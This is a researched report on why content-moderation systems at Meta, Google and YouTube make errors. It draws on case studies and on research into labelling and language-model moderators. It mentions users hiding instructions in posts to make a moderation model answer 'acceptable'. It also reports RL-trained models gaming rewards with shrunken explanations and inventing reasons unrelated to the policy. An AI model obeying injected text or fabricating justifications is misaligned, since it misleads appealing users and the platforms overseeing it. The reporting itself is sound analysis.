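The minimum error rate doubled. Users appealed almost the same share of removals in both periods, just under 3%, so a change in their willingness to appeal probably doesn't explain the increase. The simplest explanation is that a larger share of removals were wrong.

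This doesn't compare software with people under equal conditions, because YouTube in effect removed the human check and lowered its threshold at the same time. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where it thought missed violations would do more harm. It also assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have raised the success rate a little.

In the same months, Facebook removed 22.5 million items as hate speech, up from 9.6 million in the previous quarter, partly because it had extended automated detection to more languages. Removals of content about suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to about 0.9 million, which Facebook blamed on the shortage of reviewers. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals during this period, so their number dropped sharply. This made reversals a misleading measure of its mistakes, because judging by them, Facebook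 would have seemed to be making far fewer.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The most detailed outside review of how a platform treated two languages concerns May 2021, when protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts, and other groups complained that antisemitic posts stayed up. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, called for an independent inquiry, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy BSR. In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, BSR (2022) drew on Meta's internal data, individual cases, and interviews with staff and affected people.

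BSR found both kinds of error in both languages, with more wrongful removals per user in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Its systems also flagged potentially violating content without user reports at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed this difference largely to the missing Hebrew classifier and to Meta's rules on terrorist organizations, which reflect US law.

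BSR also described how reviewers' mistakes could pass into the software. Arabic dialects differ a lot, and Meta may not have sent posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who understood them. Because Meta trained its Arabic classifiers on reviewers' past decisions, BSR thought the training data "likely reproduces the errors of human reviewers", who lacked the necessary knowledge of language and culture. Palestinian Arabic is also less common than some other dialects, so the classifiers would have fewer examples to learn from. Hebrew reviewers had an easier task because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in one country.

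Sap and colleagues found the same mechanism in tweets in African American English by comparing the labels with the classifier's output. BSR instead inferred it from interviews, cases and enforcement data. It called misdirected posts a "possible" cause and recommended that Meta investigate both the routing and the classifiers' error rates for Palestinian Arabic. It did not publish an error rate for any dialect.

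BSR's comparison per user shows that Arabic speakers bore more of the mistakes. It is weaker evidence that Meta's system was less accurate in Arabic, though BSR thought this was probably true too. If Meta removed 100 posts for every 1,000 Arabic speakers and 20 for every 1,000 Hebrew speakers, and 10% of removals were wrong in both languages, Arabic speakers would suffer five times as many wrongful removals per user, even though a removal in either language was equally likely to be correct. BSR had no data on how often people in each language broke the rules, and it noted that nobody had established what the right rate of enforcement would be.

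Some removals resulted from a disputed rule rather than from misread posts. Meta banned praise of designated terrorist organizations and made no exception for praise of how they governed. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians, unlike Israelis, could break this rule by discussing local politics. A labeller who marked a post praising a Hamas-run public service as a violation would have applied the rule correctly.

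Each wrongful removal could also add a strike to the user's account, and strikes could make the account harder to find or stop the user from posting advertisements. Meta cancelled a strike if the user appealed successfully, but users who never appealed kept theirs. On the busiest days, Meta received up to ten times the usual number of cases and didn't have enough speakers of either language to handle them.

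### What Meta changed after the review

BSR made 21 recommendations. In a progress update, Meta (2024) reported that it had completed 14, including four it had finished by its first reply. Five were still in progress, and it had dropped two. In January 2024, Meta replaced the ban on "praise" with a narrower ban on "glorification" and allowed more political discussion of designated groups, for example in connection with elections and peace agreements. It also stopped giving strikes for some unclear references to such groups.

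Meta took longer to address the problem with dialects and was still working on it three years after the crisis. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, it improved how it directed Arabic posts to reviewers and added moderators for Hebrew. Meta concluded in an internal assessment that sorting posts by dialect would make its moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise, which supports BSR's suspicion. Meta gave no error rates for either language in the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the changes helped.

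### Language models in place of reviewers

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its moderation "over the next few years". Meta would introduce each system once it consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against losing an account. Meta said that in early tests the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

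The change came faster than "the next few years" suggests. By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of 2026. These figures come from the Financial Times, as reported by Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. (The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the halfway point to 2025, but June 2026 fits better with Meta's announcement in March.)

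Meta's main evidence that the models are ready is its claim, made to several newspapers, that in tests they make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Some employees disagree. They told the Guardian in November that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down acceptable posts, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They also said that layoffs had left "skeleton teams" and that users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected.

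The employees can see cases that outsiders can't, but they gave no error rate, and they may judge the replacement harshly because they have just watched colleagues lose their jobs. Numbers from outside the company are also inconclusive. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But a monitoring group only hears of some takedowns, and it will hear of more as it becomes better known.

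It is also hard to tell which system made a given mistake. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its account bans and let a human review appeals. When the New York Times asked about five banned accounts, Meta replied that its older tools had banned all of them. Wallace describes how the company has also blamed automated systems for errors that affected political accounts in Brazil and the United States that autumn, but an automated system isn't necessarily a language model.

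### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

This figure is relative to the human error rate, which Meta hasn't given for its tests. If human reviewers got 10% of decisions wrong, the models would get 8.7% wrong. Meta also hasn't said whether "mistakes" includes missed violations as well as wrongful removals.

The figure also depends on whose label counted as correct. According to The Decoder, Meta trains the models on its human reviewers' past decisions. If people with the same habits also supplied the reference labels for the tests, the models would get credit for copying those habits. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 posts are harmless remarks in a dialect, and the reference labels wrongly call them violations. The human reviewers, a few of whom speak the dialect, flag only 25 of them, while the model flags all 50. The test would then score the model higher than the reviewers on these posts,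 even though the model was wrong about every one.

| | Human reviewers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes on the other 950 posts | 75 | 87 |
| Dialect posts wrongly flagged | 25 | 50 |
| Dialect posts correctly left up | 25 | 0 |
| Mistakes according to the reference labels | 100 | 87 |
| Real mistakes | 100 | 137 |

The model makes 37% more mistakes than the reviewers, but it appears to make 13% fewer when measured against the reference labels, because the test counts the reviewers' 25 correct decisions about the dialect as errors. No published evidence suggests that Meta's tests went this badly wrong, but the published figure isn't enough to rule it out.

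Even with perfect reference labels, an overall average can hide worse results in some languages. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and nine-tenths of the posts are in languages where the model makes 20% fewer mistakes than people do. In the remaining tenth, it makes 50% more. Overall, the model makes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times as many mistakes as people, or 13% fewer. Meta's figure would be accurate, and so would an employee's complaint that moderation had become much worse in the languages they work with. The average could also hide worse results for a group of people within one language.

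The total number of errors can also rise even if the error rate falls. Because software is cheap to run, Meta may use it to check posts that nobody would have reviewed before. If Meta made 30% more decisions with a 13% lower error rate, it would make about 13% more mistakes (1.3 × 0.87 = 1.13).

The models may well improve on the old system, including in Arabic. If many of the reviewers in May 2021 didn't understand the dialect they were reviewing, their accuracy should be easy to beat. A language model has also learned from a great deal of text besides Meta's past decisions, so it may understand phrases that the reviewers misread. And it can handle a tenfold increase in cases overnight, which Meta's Arabic and Hebrew reviewers could not.

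Error rates for each language, based on labels from people who speak the relevant dialect, would do much to settle the dispute. Meta probably already has some of this data. It samples and labels posts in multiple languages to calculate its worldwide precision, but publishes only the combined result for each platform.

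## Individual cases traced to their cause

In a few cases, an oversight body, a court or a journalist has published enough detail for outsiders to follow a platform's decision from the written rule to the last appeal and look for the step that went wrong. These accounts can help show why a platform removed a particular post, which error rates don't.

### Breast cancer photographs removed as nudity

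In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign. The image had a title in Portuguese and eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to recognize nudity removed the post without human involvement. The user appealed to Facebook (now Meta) and then to the Oversight Board, which took the case on December 1. Facebook noticed its mistake and restored the post only after the Board took the case, about a month after the campaign had ended.

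The written rule allowed the post because, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook banned uncovered female nipples but listed "breast cancer awareness" among the exceptions. Instagram's shorter guidelines left this exception out, and the removal notice cited only those guidelines. The omission could have persuaded the user that the post was forbidden, but it didn't cause the removal.

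The Board and Meta disagreed about the cause. The Board thought the software had failed to recognize the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Meta denied this in its reply, *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said its models do take account of text in images, but it couldn't exempt every image containing those words because some people use them to get forbidden pictures past the filter. Meta blamed the training data, which had few examples of breast cancer posts because they are very rare compared with posts that break the nudity rule.

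If the company was right, all the labels may have been correct. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 forbidden pictures with visible nipples and 20 permitted ones about breast cancer. A model that marks all of them as violations will be right 99.8% of the time, so learning the exception would barely improve its accuracy. Dixon and colleagues found a similar problem with the word "gay" on Wikipedia. The Board may also have been partly right, since a model trained on few such posts in any language may handle Portuguese ones especially badly.

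The company added breast cancer awareness to the exceptions in Instagram's guidelines, and in July 2021 it improved the software that looks for breast cancer context in text. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the improvement helped send human reviewers 2,500 items that the system would previously have removed. Reviewers may still have removed some of these, but given how many there were, the Brazilian post was probably not an isolated mistake.

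Meta declined to guarantee that a person would review appeals against automated nudity removals, and similar mistakes continued. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* concerns an animated video that taught women how to check their breasts for cancer. A user in Spain posted it in 2014, and fewer than 500 people had viewed it when Meta removed it nine years later. Meta restored the video after the Board asked about it. The Board found no explanation for the delay, so this removal may have had a different cause.

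### A father's photographs for the doctor

The words on the image in the Brazilian case explained why it was acceptable, but a photograph may contain no such explanation. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022), a New York Times article, describes what happened to a father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark. One Friday night in February 2021, he noticed that his son's penis was swollen and took photographs to track the problem. His wife called their health care provider, and a nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to review before a video appointment the next morning.

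Google's system for detecting child sexual abuse images flagged the photographs. Google disabled Mark's account, and the police opened an investigation. Mark lost his contacts, emails, photos and mobile phone plan, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*. In December he received a letter from the San Francisco police with copies of search warrants served on Google and his internet provider. An investigator had asked for everything in his Google account, including searches, messages and location history, according to Hill's article, as quoted in Max Frequency's *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022).

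The photographs were new, so the flag must have come from a classifier rather than hash matching. The classifier correctly detected a naked child's genitals. But the reason for taking the photographs came from a phone call with a nurse, which was not part of the classifier's input. A labeller who saw only the photographs might well have labelled them the same way, so having more people label such pictures in isolation would not fix the problem.

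A human reviewer can correct this kind of error if they learn the context and are willing to use it. EFF reports that Google employees looked through Mark's whole collection of family and friend photos as well as the flagged picture. The San Francisco police concluded that no crime had occurred, and police in Houston cleared another father whom Google had flagged. Mark sent Google the police's conclusion, but the company refused to hear his appeal and still wouldn't restore his account after the New York Times contacted it.

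The original report can reasonably be defended. Missing real abuse can leave a child in danger, so a company might accept some wrongful flags and let the police investigate. But this defence relies on the police to find the mistakes, so it doesn't justify the company continuing to punish someone the police have cleared.

### One meaning for the word "shaheed"

Better software and more careful reviewers can't correct a fault in the rule itself. Meta keeps a list of people and organizations it considers dangerous, based partly on US government lists. It removed any post that called a listed person "shaheed", because it took the word to mean "martyr" and treated it as praise. Meta normally allows news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation of people on the list, but it made no exceptions for "shaheed". Each removal led to a severe strike against the user's account.

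Arabic speakers, and speakers of languages that have borrowed the word, also use "shaheed" for people killed in accidents, wars and natural disasters, and some parents give it to their children as a name. The New Zealand government used the plural for the victims of the Christchurch shooting. Meta knew it was removing harmless posts under its rule and began to review the rule in 2020, but couldn't agree on a replacement. In February 2023 it asked the Oversight Board for advice. Meta thought "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals under its rules than any other word or phrase.

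The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, gives the example of a complaint about the state of a road that is named after a listed person and has "shaheed" in its name. A labeller who marked this complaint as a violation would have applied Meta's rule correctly, and a classifier trained on the label would have learned the rule correctly. The removal would have counted as correct in Meta's precision figure.

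The Board also thought the rule caused ordinary mistakes. A family might call a relative killed in a terrorist attack "shaheed" and condemn the attackers by name. The post wouldn't break the rule, because the relative isn't on the list. But a hurried reviewer or a crude classifier may remove it because it contains both the word and a listed name.

The Board recommended that Meta stop treating the word "shaheed" alone as a violation. Under its proposal, Meta would remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one (or a call for others to do so), or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. The exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation would apply even when a signal was present.

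| Post that calls a listed person "shaheed" | Old rule | Board's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a road named after the person | Remove | Leave up |
| Government press release confirming the person's death | Remove | Leave up |
| News report of the death, with a photograph of the person holding a gun | Remove | Leave up |
| The same photograph, posted without any reporting or discussion | Remove | Remove |
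| Celebration of an attack the person carried out | Remove | Remove |

A minority of the Board disagreed. Some would have kept the ban because terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others wanted Meta to err on the side of safety, since there was little data on the harm the word did or the number of wrongful removals. The majority replied that research had shown no causal link between the word and violence, and that Meta's other rules would still cover open glorification.

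The Board had delayed its opinion after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, to check that its advice would hold up in a crisis. It commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after the attack, and only two supported Hamas. But the researchers could see only posts that were still on Meta's platforms. Meta had been removing posts that applied the word to listed people, so the review probably missed many of the posts most relevant to the dispute.

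Meta tested the proposal on real posts from countries where the word "shaheed" is common. It found that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting too much other speech. In July 2024 it promised to adopt the new approach in full, according to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*. It had warned earlier that reviewers might struggle to tell whether a post with a picture of an armed man was neutral discussion. Meta also said it didn't expect to publish accuracy figures by language or region.

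### The Brazilian election dispute

A platform can also restrict acceptable posts for reasons other than a wrong standard, and Meta gave such explanations for several disputes in autumn 2026. On October 10, about two weeks before Brazil's presidential runoff, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) that Meta was limiting his reach and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Wallace reports that the campaign said Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts and that its automatic translation had turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president". The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

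On October 15 the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay a daily fine. Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors. It also listed 17 measures it had taken, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation that a "technical error" had caused them. This is a good argument against a purely random fault, which should affect both campaigns about equally if there are enough cases. But a technical fault can affect one campaign more without anyone intending it, for example if it mainly affects accounts that are growing quickly. "Technical error" could also describe either a broken server or a classifier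 trained on bad labels.

Some of the evidence is consistent with a wrong standard. Meta told the court that its chatbot, Meta AI, had refused 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro and 98.1% of requests relating to Lula (Macia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*). A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The chatbot may have had a stricter rule about pictures of a sitting president, or may have learned to treat Lula's name as a warning sign. *Ministério Público encurrala Meta para barrar bloqueios e restrições nas eleições* (Oliveira, 2026) also reports that groups supporting Lula had faced accusations of terrorism. If a classifier made those accusations after processing the groups' posts, it was judging content, and its training data would be an obvious place to look for the fault.

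On November 10 the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais. The judge who led the case, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, said that Meta had answered late and incompletely, had submitted reports in English and had made statements too general to check. He accepted that the company had taken steps to reduce the gap in the chatbot's refusals but found that it hadn't proved equal treatment. He also said that the court couldn't conclude that Meta had deliberately tried to unbalance the election, a finding that would take strong evidence from a more suitable proceeding. This type of case follows a summary procedure with no room for expert examination or complex technical evidence, according to his opinion in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026).

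The ruling therefore doesn't establish what caused the restrictions, and Meta's technical documents about its algorithms remain sealed. A separate lawsuit may reveal more about the cause. Federal prosecutors sued Meta on October 21 over what they say are more than a thousand cases of disproportionate moderation and asked for human review of the decisions, according to Nery (2026, *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral*).

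### The No Kings suspension

On October 17, during protests across the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, which opposes President Trump. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organizers couldn't post again until more than three hours after the suspension began, according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

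Meta first said that posting, sharing or commenting at very high frequency can trigger its automated systems. The organizers replied that they had shared only a handful of updates and some livestreams, according to NefoGO's *Meta Apologizes After Automated Error Suspends Voting Rights Protest Group on Instagram*. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) reports that the next day Meta said instead that a tool linked to Anthropic's AI model Claude had read profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times normal human browsing speed. Meta's security system had mistaken these bursts of activity for a bot, and the company apologized.

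If the second explanation is right, the system reacted to the speed of the requests and would have suspended the account whatever the coalition had posted, so correcting labels for hate speech or political content would not have prevented the suspension. Meta would need to change the speed limit or find a better way to tell a harmful bot from a user's software. But the coalition also said it had received reports that posts with its hashtag and posts about early voting were restricted across Meta's platforms, and one account's reading speed wouldn't obviously explain those restrictions.

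Ten days later, while the Florida Senate candidate Angie Nixon's campaign was posting from a rally, Meta suspended an Instagram page she used to reach Latino voters. According to Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, the notice cited Meta's rules on "account integrity", and the page was back by early the next morning. Wallace reports that Meta again blamed an error in its systems. The notice is consistent with a fault in account security, but it doesn't show what triggered the suspension.

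### How much one case can prove

A well-documented case can show that a particular kind of failure happens. The Brazilian cancer post shows that a classifier can fail to apply an exception written into the policy. Mark's case shows that human review and a police clearance may not be enough to get an account back.

These cases don't show how often such failures happen, because the Oversight Board selects its cases and journalists prefer stories that readers will understand. Almost anyone can see that a breast cancer campaign is harmless, but few people outside a community will recognize a harmless joke in its dialect. Misread dialect could therefore cause far more wrongful removals than forgotten medical exceptions and still produce fewer famous cases. Missed violations may also be harder to find among such cases, since a user whose threat stays up has no reason to appeal.

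A platform could find out how common each cause is by tracing a random sample of its removals in the same way. After the breast cancer case, the Board recommended a similar measure, a continuous audit of a representative sample of automated removals. Meta replied that it already did this, but the Board later noted that the company had published nothing to demonstrate it.

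## Trials of ways to reduce the errors

The newspaper could have kept the split vote on the Thursday comment in its training data, given a language model the full rule, sent the comment to a moderator, or hired labellers who knew about the local planning dispute. Researchers have tested a version of each idea.

### Training on split votes

If two of three labellers say that a comment breaks the rule, a majority vote records only "violates", while a soft label records 67% "violates" and 33% "acceptable".

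This changes what the model learns, because training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, gives the usual loss for soft labels:

loss = −Σ q log p

The sum runs over the possible answers, q is the share of labellers who chose an answer, and p is the probability the model gives that answer. The results for the comment with three labellers are as follows.

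| Model's probability of "violates" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.03 |

The model minimizes its loss by being nearly certain when trained on the majority label, but by predicting 0.67 when trained on the soft label. The soft-label loss equals the average of the losses for the three separate votes, so a company could get the same effect by using each vote as its own training example.

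*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on logical inference, politeness and ambiguous photographs. Soft labels brought the models' predictions 13% to 32% closer to the spread of human answers. The paper gives 32% as the average, but its detailed results support that figure only for the photographs. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference questions and did not change significantly on the other two tasks. None of the tasks used moderation data, and each inference question had 100 labels, far more than a platform is likely to pay for.

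Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found less benefit for hate speech. They used a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They also tried a model with a separate output for each of 106 labellers and averaged the outputs. The last column covers posts on which the labellers split between "hateful" and "offensive".

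| Training | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| One output per labeller | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Soft labels lowered the model's confidence in its wrong decisions but did not reduce the number of them. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the errors have to be addressed earlier, during labelling, for example by having labellers rate harm on a five-point scale.

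The accuracy figures may understate how well all three models performed, because the majority vote is treated as correct. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. When a panel of three splits two to one on this post, the majority will choose "hateful" only 60% of the time. A model that always predicted the wider public's majority view would therefore match just 60% of the recorded labels on such posts, which is about what these models achieved.

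The dataset also gives some evidence about why people disagreed, because labellers marked the words that justified their answers. In 58% of the pairs where one person chose "hateful" and the other "offensive", at least half of the words marked by either person were marked by both. This suggests that many of them noticed the same insult but disagreed about whether it was hateful or only offensive, although in a short post two people may mark the same word for different reasons.

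Soft labels could still help a platform choose a meaningful threshold. If a score estimates the share of people who would object to a comment, the newspaper can delete only comments that at least two-thirds would object to. But soft labels also include votes from people who answered the wrong question, so Carla's vote would still count for a fifth of the label on the Thursday comment.

### Choosing a jury

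A soft label shows how many people object but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets the system's operator decide whose views count.

The method needs a dataset that records each labeller's answers and personal traits. Gordon and colleagues used the one from Kumar's survey to train a model to predict how each labeller would rate a comment that none of them had seen. The model works much like a film recommendation service, combining the comment's text with data about the labeller and the labeller's groups.

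The operator then chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws twelve labellers who fit this description, predicts the toxicity rating from 0 to 4 that each would give, and averages the ratings. It repeats this 100 times and takes the median of the averages, so that one unusual jury can't decide the result. A final score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

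Suppose the model predicts that men would rate a comment 0.8 and women would rate it 1.3. A jury of eight men and four women gives an average of 0.97, so the comment stays up. If a woman replaces one of the men, the average rises to 1.01 and the comment comes down. The software can search for the smallest change in the jury that reverses the decision, so the operator can see how much a verdict depends on who is on the jury.

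This jury can label a comment toxic without a majority. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and the other nine see nothing wrong with it and rate it 0, the average is 1, which is enough for the comment to count as toxic.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody. For Black labellers, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the groups people belonged to was off by 0.81, which fits Orlikowski's finding that group membership is a poor guide to individuals.

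Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. On average, the 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people behind the original labels. They changed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that the original labellers had disagreed about more than usual.

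Some of these changes may have come from the jury model's greater accuracy rather than from who was on the jury. It predicted the average ratings of the original panels with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier, so the two would have disagreed on some comments anyway. A jury with the same make-up as the original labellers would have been a better comparison. The jurors also never voted on these comments themselves, so the 13.6% is a difference between two sets of predictions and doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

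The biggest objection is that an operator who chooses jurors by how they are expected to vote can often get the verdict they want on a divisive comment. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity, fairness or equal representation, but three said they had considered how they expected a group to vote. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could shut out a relevant group or seat racists, and that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions. They recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries so that users can challenge it. Privacy is another difficulty, since a platform can't reserve a seat for a gay juror without recording which labellers are gay.

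### Giving the model the rule

Soft labels and juries suit a platform that wants to reflect people's opinions. If it wants to enforce a written rule, it can give the rule to a moderation model that reads policies, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, who work at Spotify, explain how this changes moderation work at companies like theirs.

The software combines an instruction, the policy and the post into one text, sometimes with a few examples of violating and acceptable posts. Staff can change the policy without relabelling anything. They can also read it and argue about it, which is much harder when the standard exists only as a pattern in thousands of labels.

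This approach could prevent the mistake behind Carla's label, because a model can take in the whole rule instead of a shortened question. But Palla and colleagues cite research showing that models perform worse as inputs get longer, even when the inputs are well below the maximum length. Other studies they cite found that bullet points, capital letters and spacing can change a model's answers.

They also point out that a large set of labels has some protection against individual mistakes, because thousands of other examples outweigh them. But a badly worded sentence in a policy can affect every post it applies to. The company will usually check whether the model applies the sentence as intended by comparing the model's decisions with human labels, so it still needs people whose judgement it trusts.

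A model may not follow even a clear rule. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) note in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a general-purpose model gives priority to its developer's instructions, so a platform's policy may conflict with rules that the platform's staff never see. Users can also hide instructions in a post, such as a last line telling the model to answer "acceptable". The tests of different criteria also showed that models can give the same verdict under rules that call for different verdicts.

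Neumann and colleagues also worry about communities that write their own rules. Volunteer moderators may keep the prompt secret to make it harder to evade, which would stop members from reading the rule the model applies. Moderators may also reword rules to suit the model instead of the members. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions. Their paper is an argument and includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

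A model that follows its instructions perfectly will still enforce a bad rule. Under Meta's old policy on "shaheed", for example, such a model would have removed the complaint about the state of the road.

### Training on a few hundred labels

Companies can also train a policy-reading model to follow their policy better, but this requires good labels, which take time to produce. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the labelling process at Meta. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples themselves. They then train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months.

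Liu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could reduce the number of labels needed. In supervised fine-tuning, the more common method, a model learns to reproduce the labelled answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes several reasoned answers to the same item and gets a reward for each. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

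Suppose three of four answers match the label and score 1, and the fourth scores 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each matching answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth has −1.73.

Liu and colleagues used three tasks based on real Meta data. Models trained with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands, so the researchers describe reinforcement learning as at least 10 times more data-efficient.

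Their figure of 100 times comes from a single task. A model answered each of 677 examples six times, and the researchers then trained it only on the 61 examples where its answers conflicted. It reached an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 when trained on all 677. The formula helps explain why so few examples were enough. If all answers to an item are right, or all are wrong, they earn the same reward for accuracy, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about the verdict.

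The same property is also a weakness. If the model contradicts a label every time, the label may be wrong, or the model may have misunderstood part of the policy, such as the exception for breast cancer awareness. Rewards for accuracy can't correct the misunderstanding if the model never gives the right answer, and the overall F1 will hardly show the problem if such cases are rare.

The models also learned shortcuts. When the reward depended mainly on the verdict, their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models fine-tuned beforehand wrote fuller explanations, but often made up plausible reasons for the labelled answer that had no basis in the policy. A user who appealed could end up disputing an explanation that had little to do with the decision.

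Liu and colleagues added rewards for a suitable length and for reasoning that followed the policy, as judged by another language model or by people. In one comparison, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61, but almost half of the model's flags were still wrong.

Written reasoning also makes the scores harder to use. The model has usually argued for a verdict before stating it, so its score tends to be close to 0 or 1, even for doubtful posts. Averaging several runs helps. If four runs on the Thursday comment gave 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.03, the average would be 0.74, which reflects a doubt that no single run reveals. In the one task for which the researchers give detailed figures, using more than four runs brought no clear further benefit.

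Needing fewer labels could save money. If a few hundred are enough, the people who wrote the policy can also provide all of them, so nobody has to reduce the rule to a short question for a contractor. However, a misreading shared by that small team would affect both the training and the test. The study gives only overall results for each task, so it doesn't show whether the models did worse in some languages or dialects.

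### Sending doubtful posts to people

A platform can also let software decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to moderators, if it can tell which are doubtful. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, used disagreement between runs of a language model to identify them.

The researchers ran GPT-5.4-Nano five times on each post, each time telling it to focus on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. In each run, the model decided whether to keep or remove the post and gave reasons. A program then measured how similar the reasons were. The researchers expected people to disagree most about posts where the reasons were similar but the verdicts differed. They tested this on 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset that keeps each labeller's answers.

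| Verdicts of the five runs | Reasons | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

The prediction held, but a platform would find the results hard to use. The runs split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so sending every split to a moderator would save little work. Sending only the 127 splits where the runs gave similar reasons would cover at most about half of the 250 posts that people disagreed about most. Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating decisions when the runs agree for similar reasons, but people disagreed more about those posts than about those where the runs agreed for different reasons. With only 41 posts, though, this result could easily change in a larger sample.

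The researchers also compared their signal with six others on the task of finding the quarter of posts that divided people most.

| Signal | ROC AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among ten runs with one instruction | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Split in the five votes | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Range of meanings in ten answers | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Difference between the five sets of reasons | 0.68 | 0.51 |
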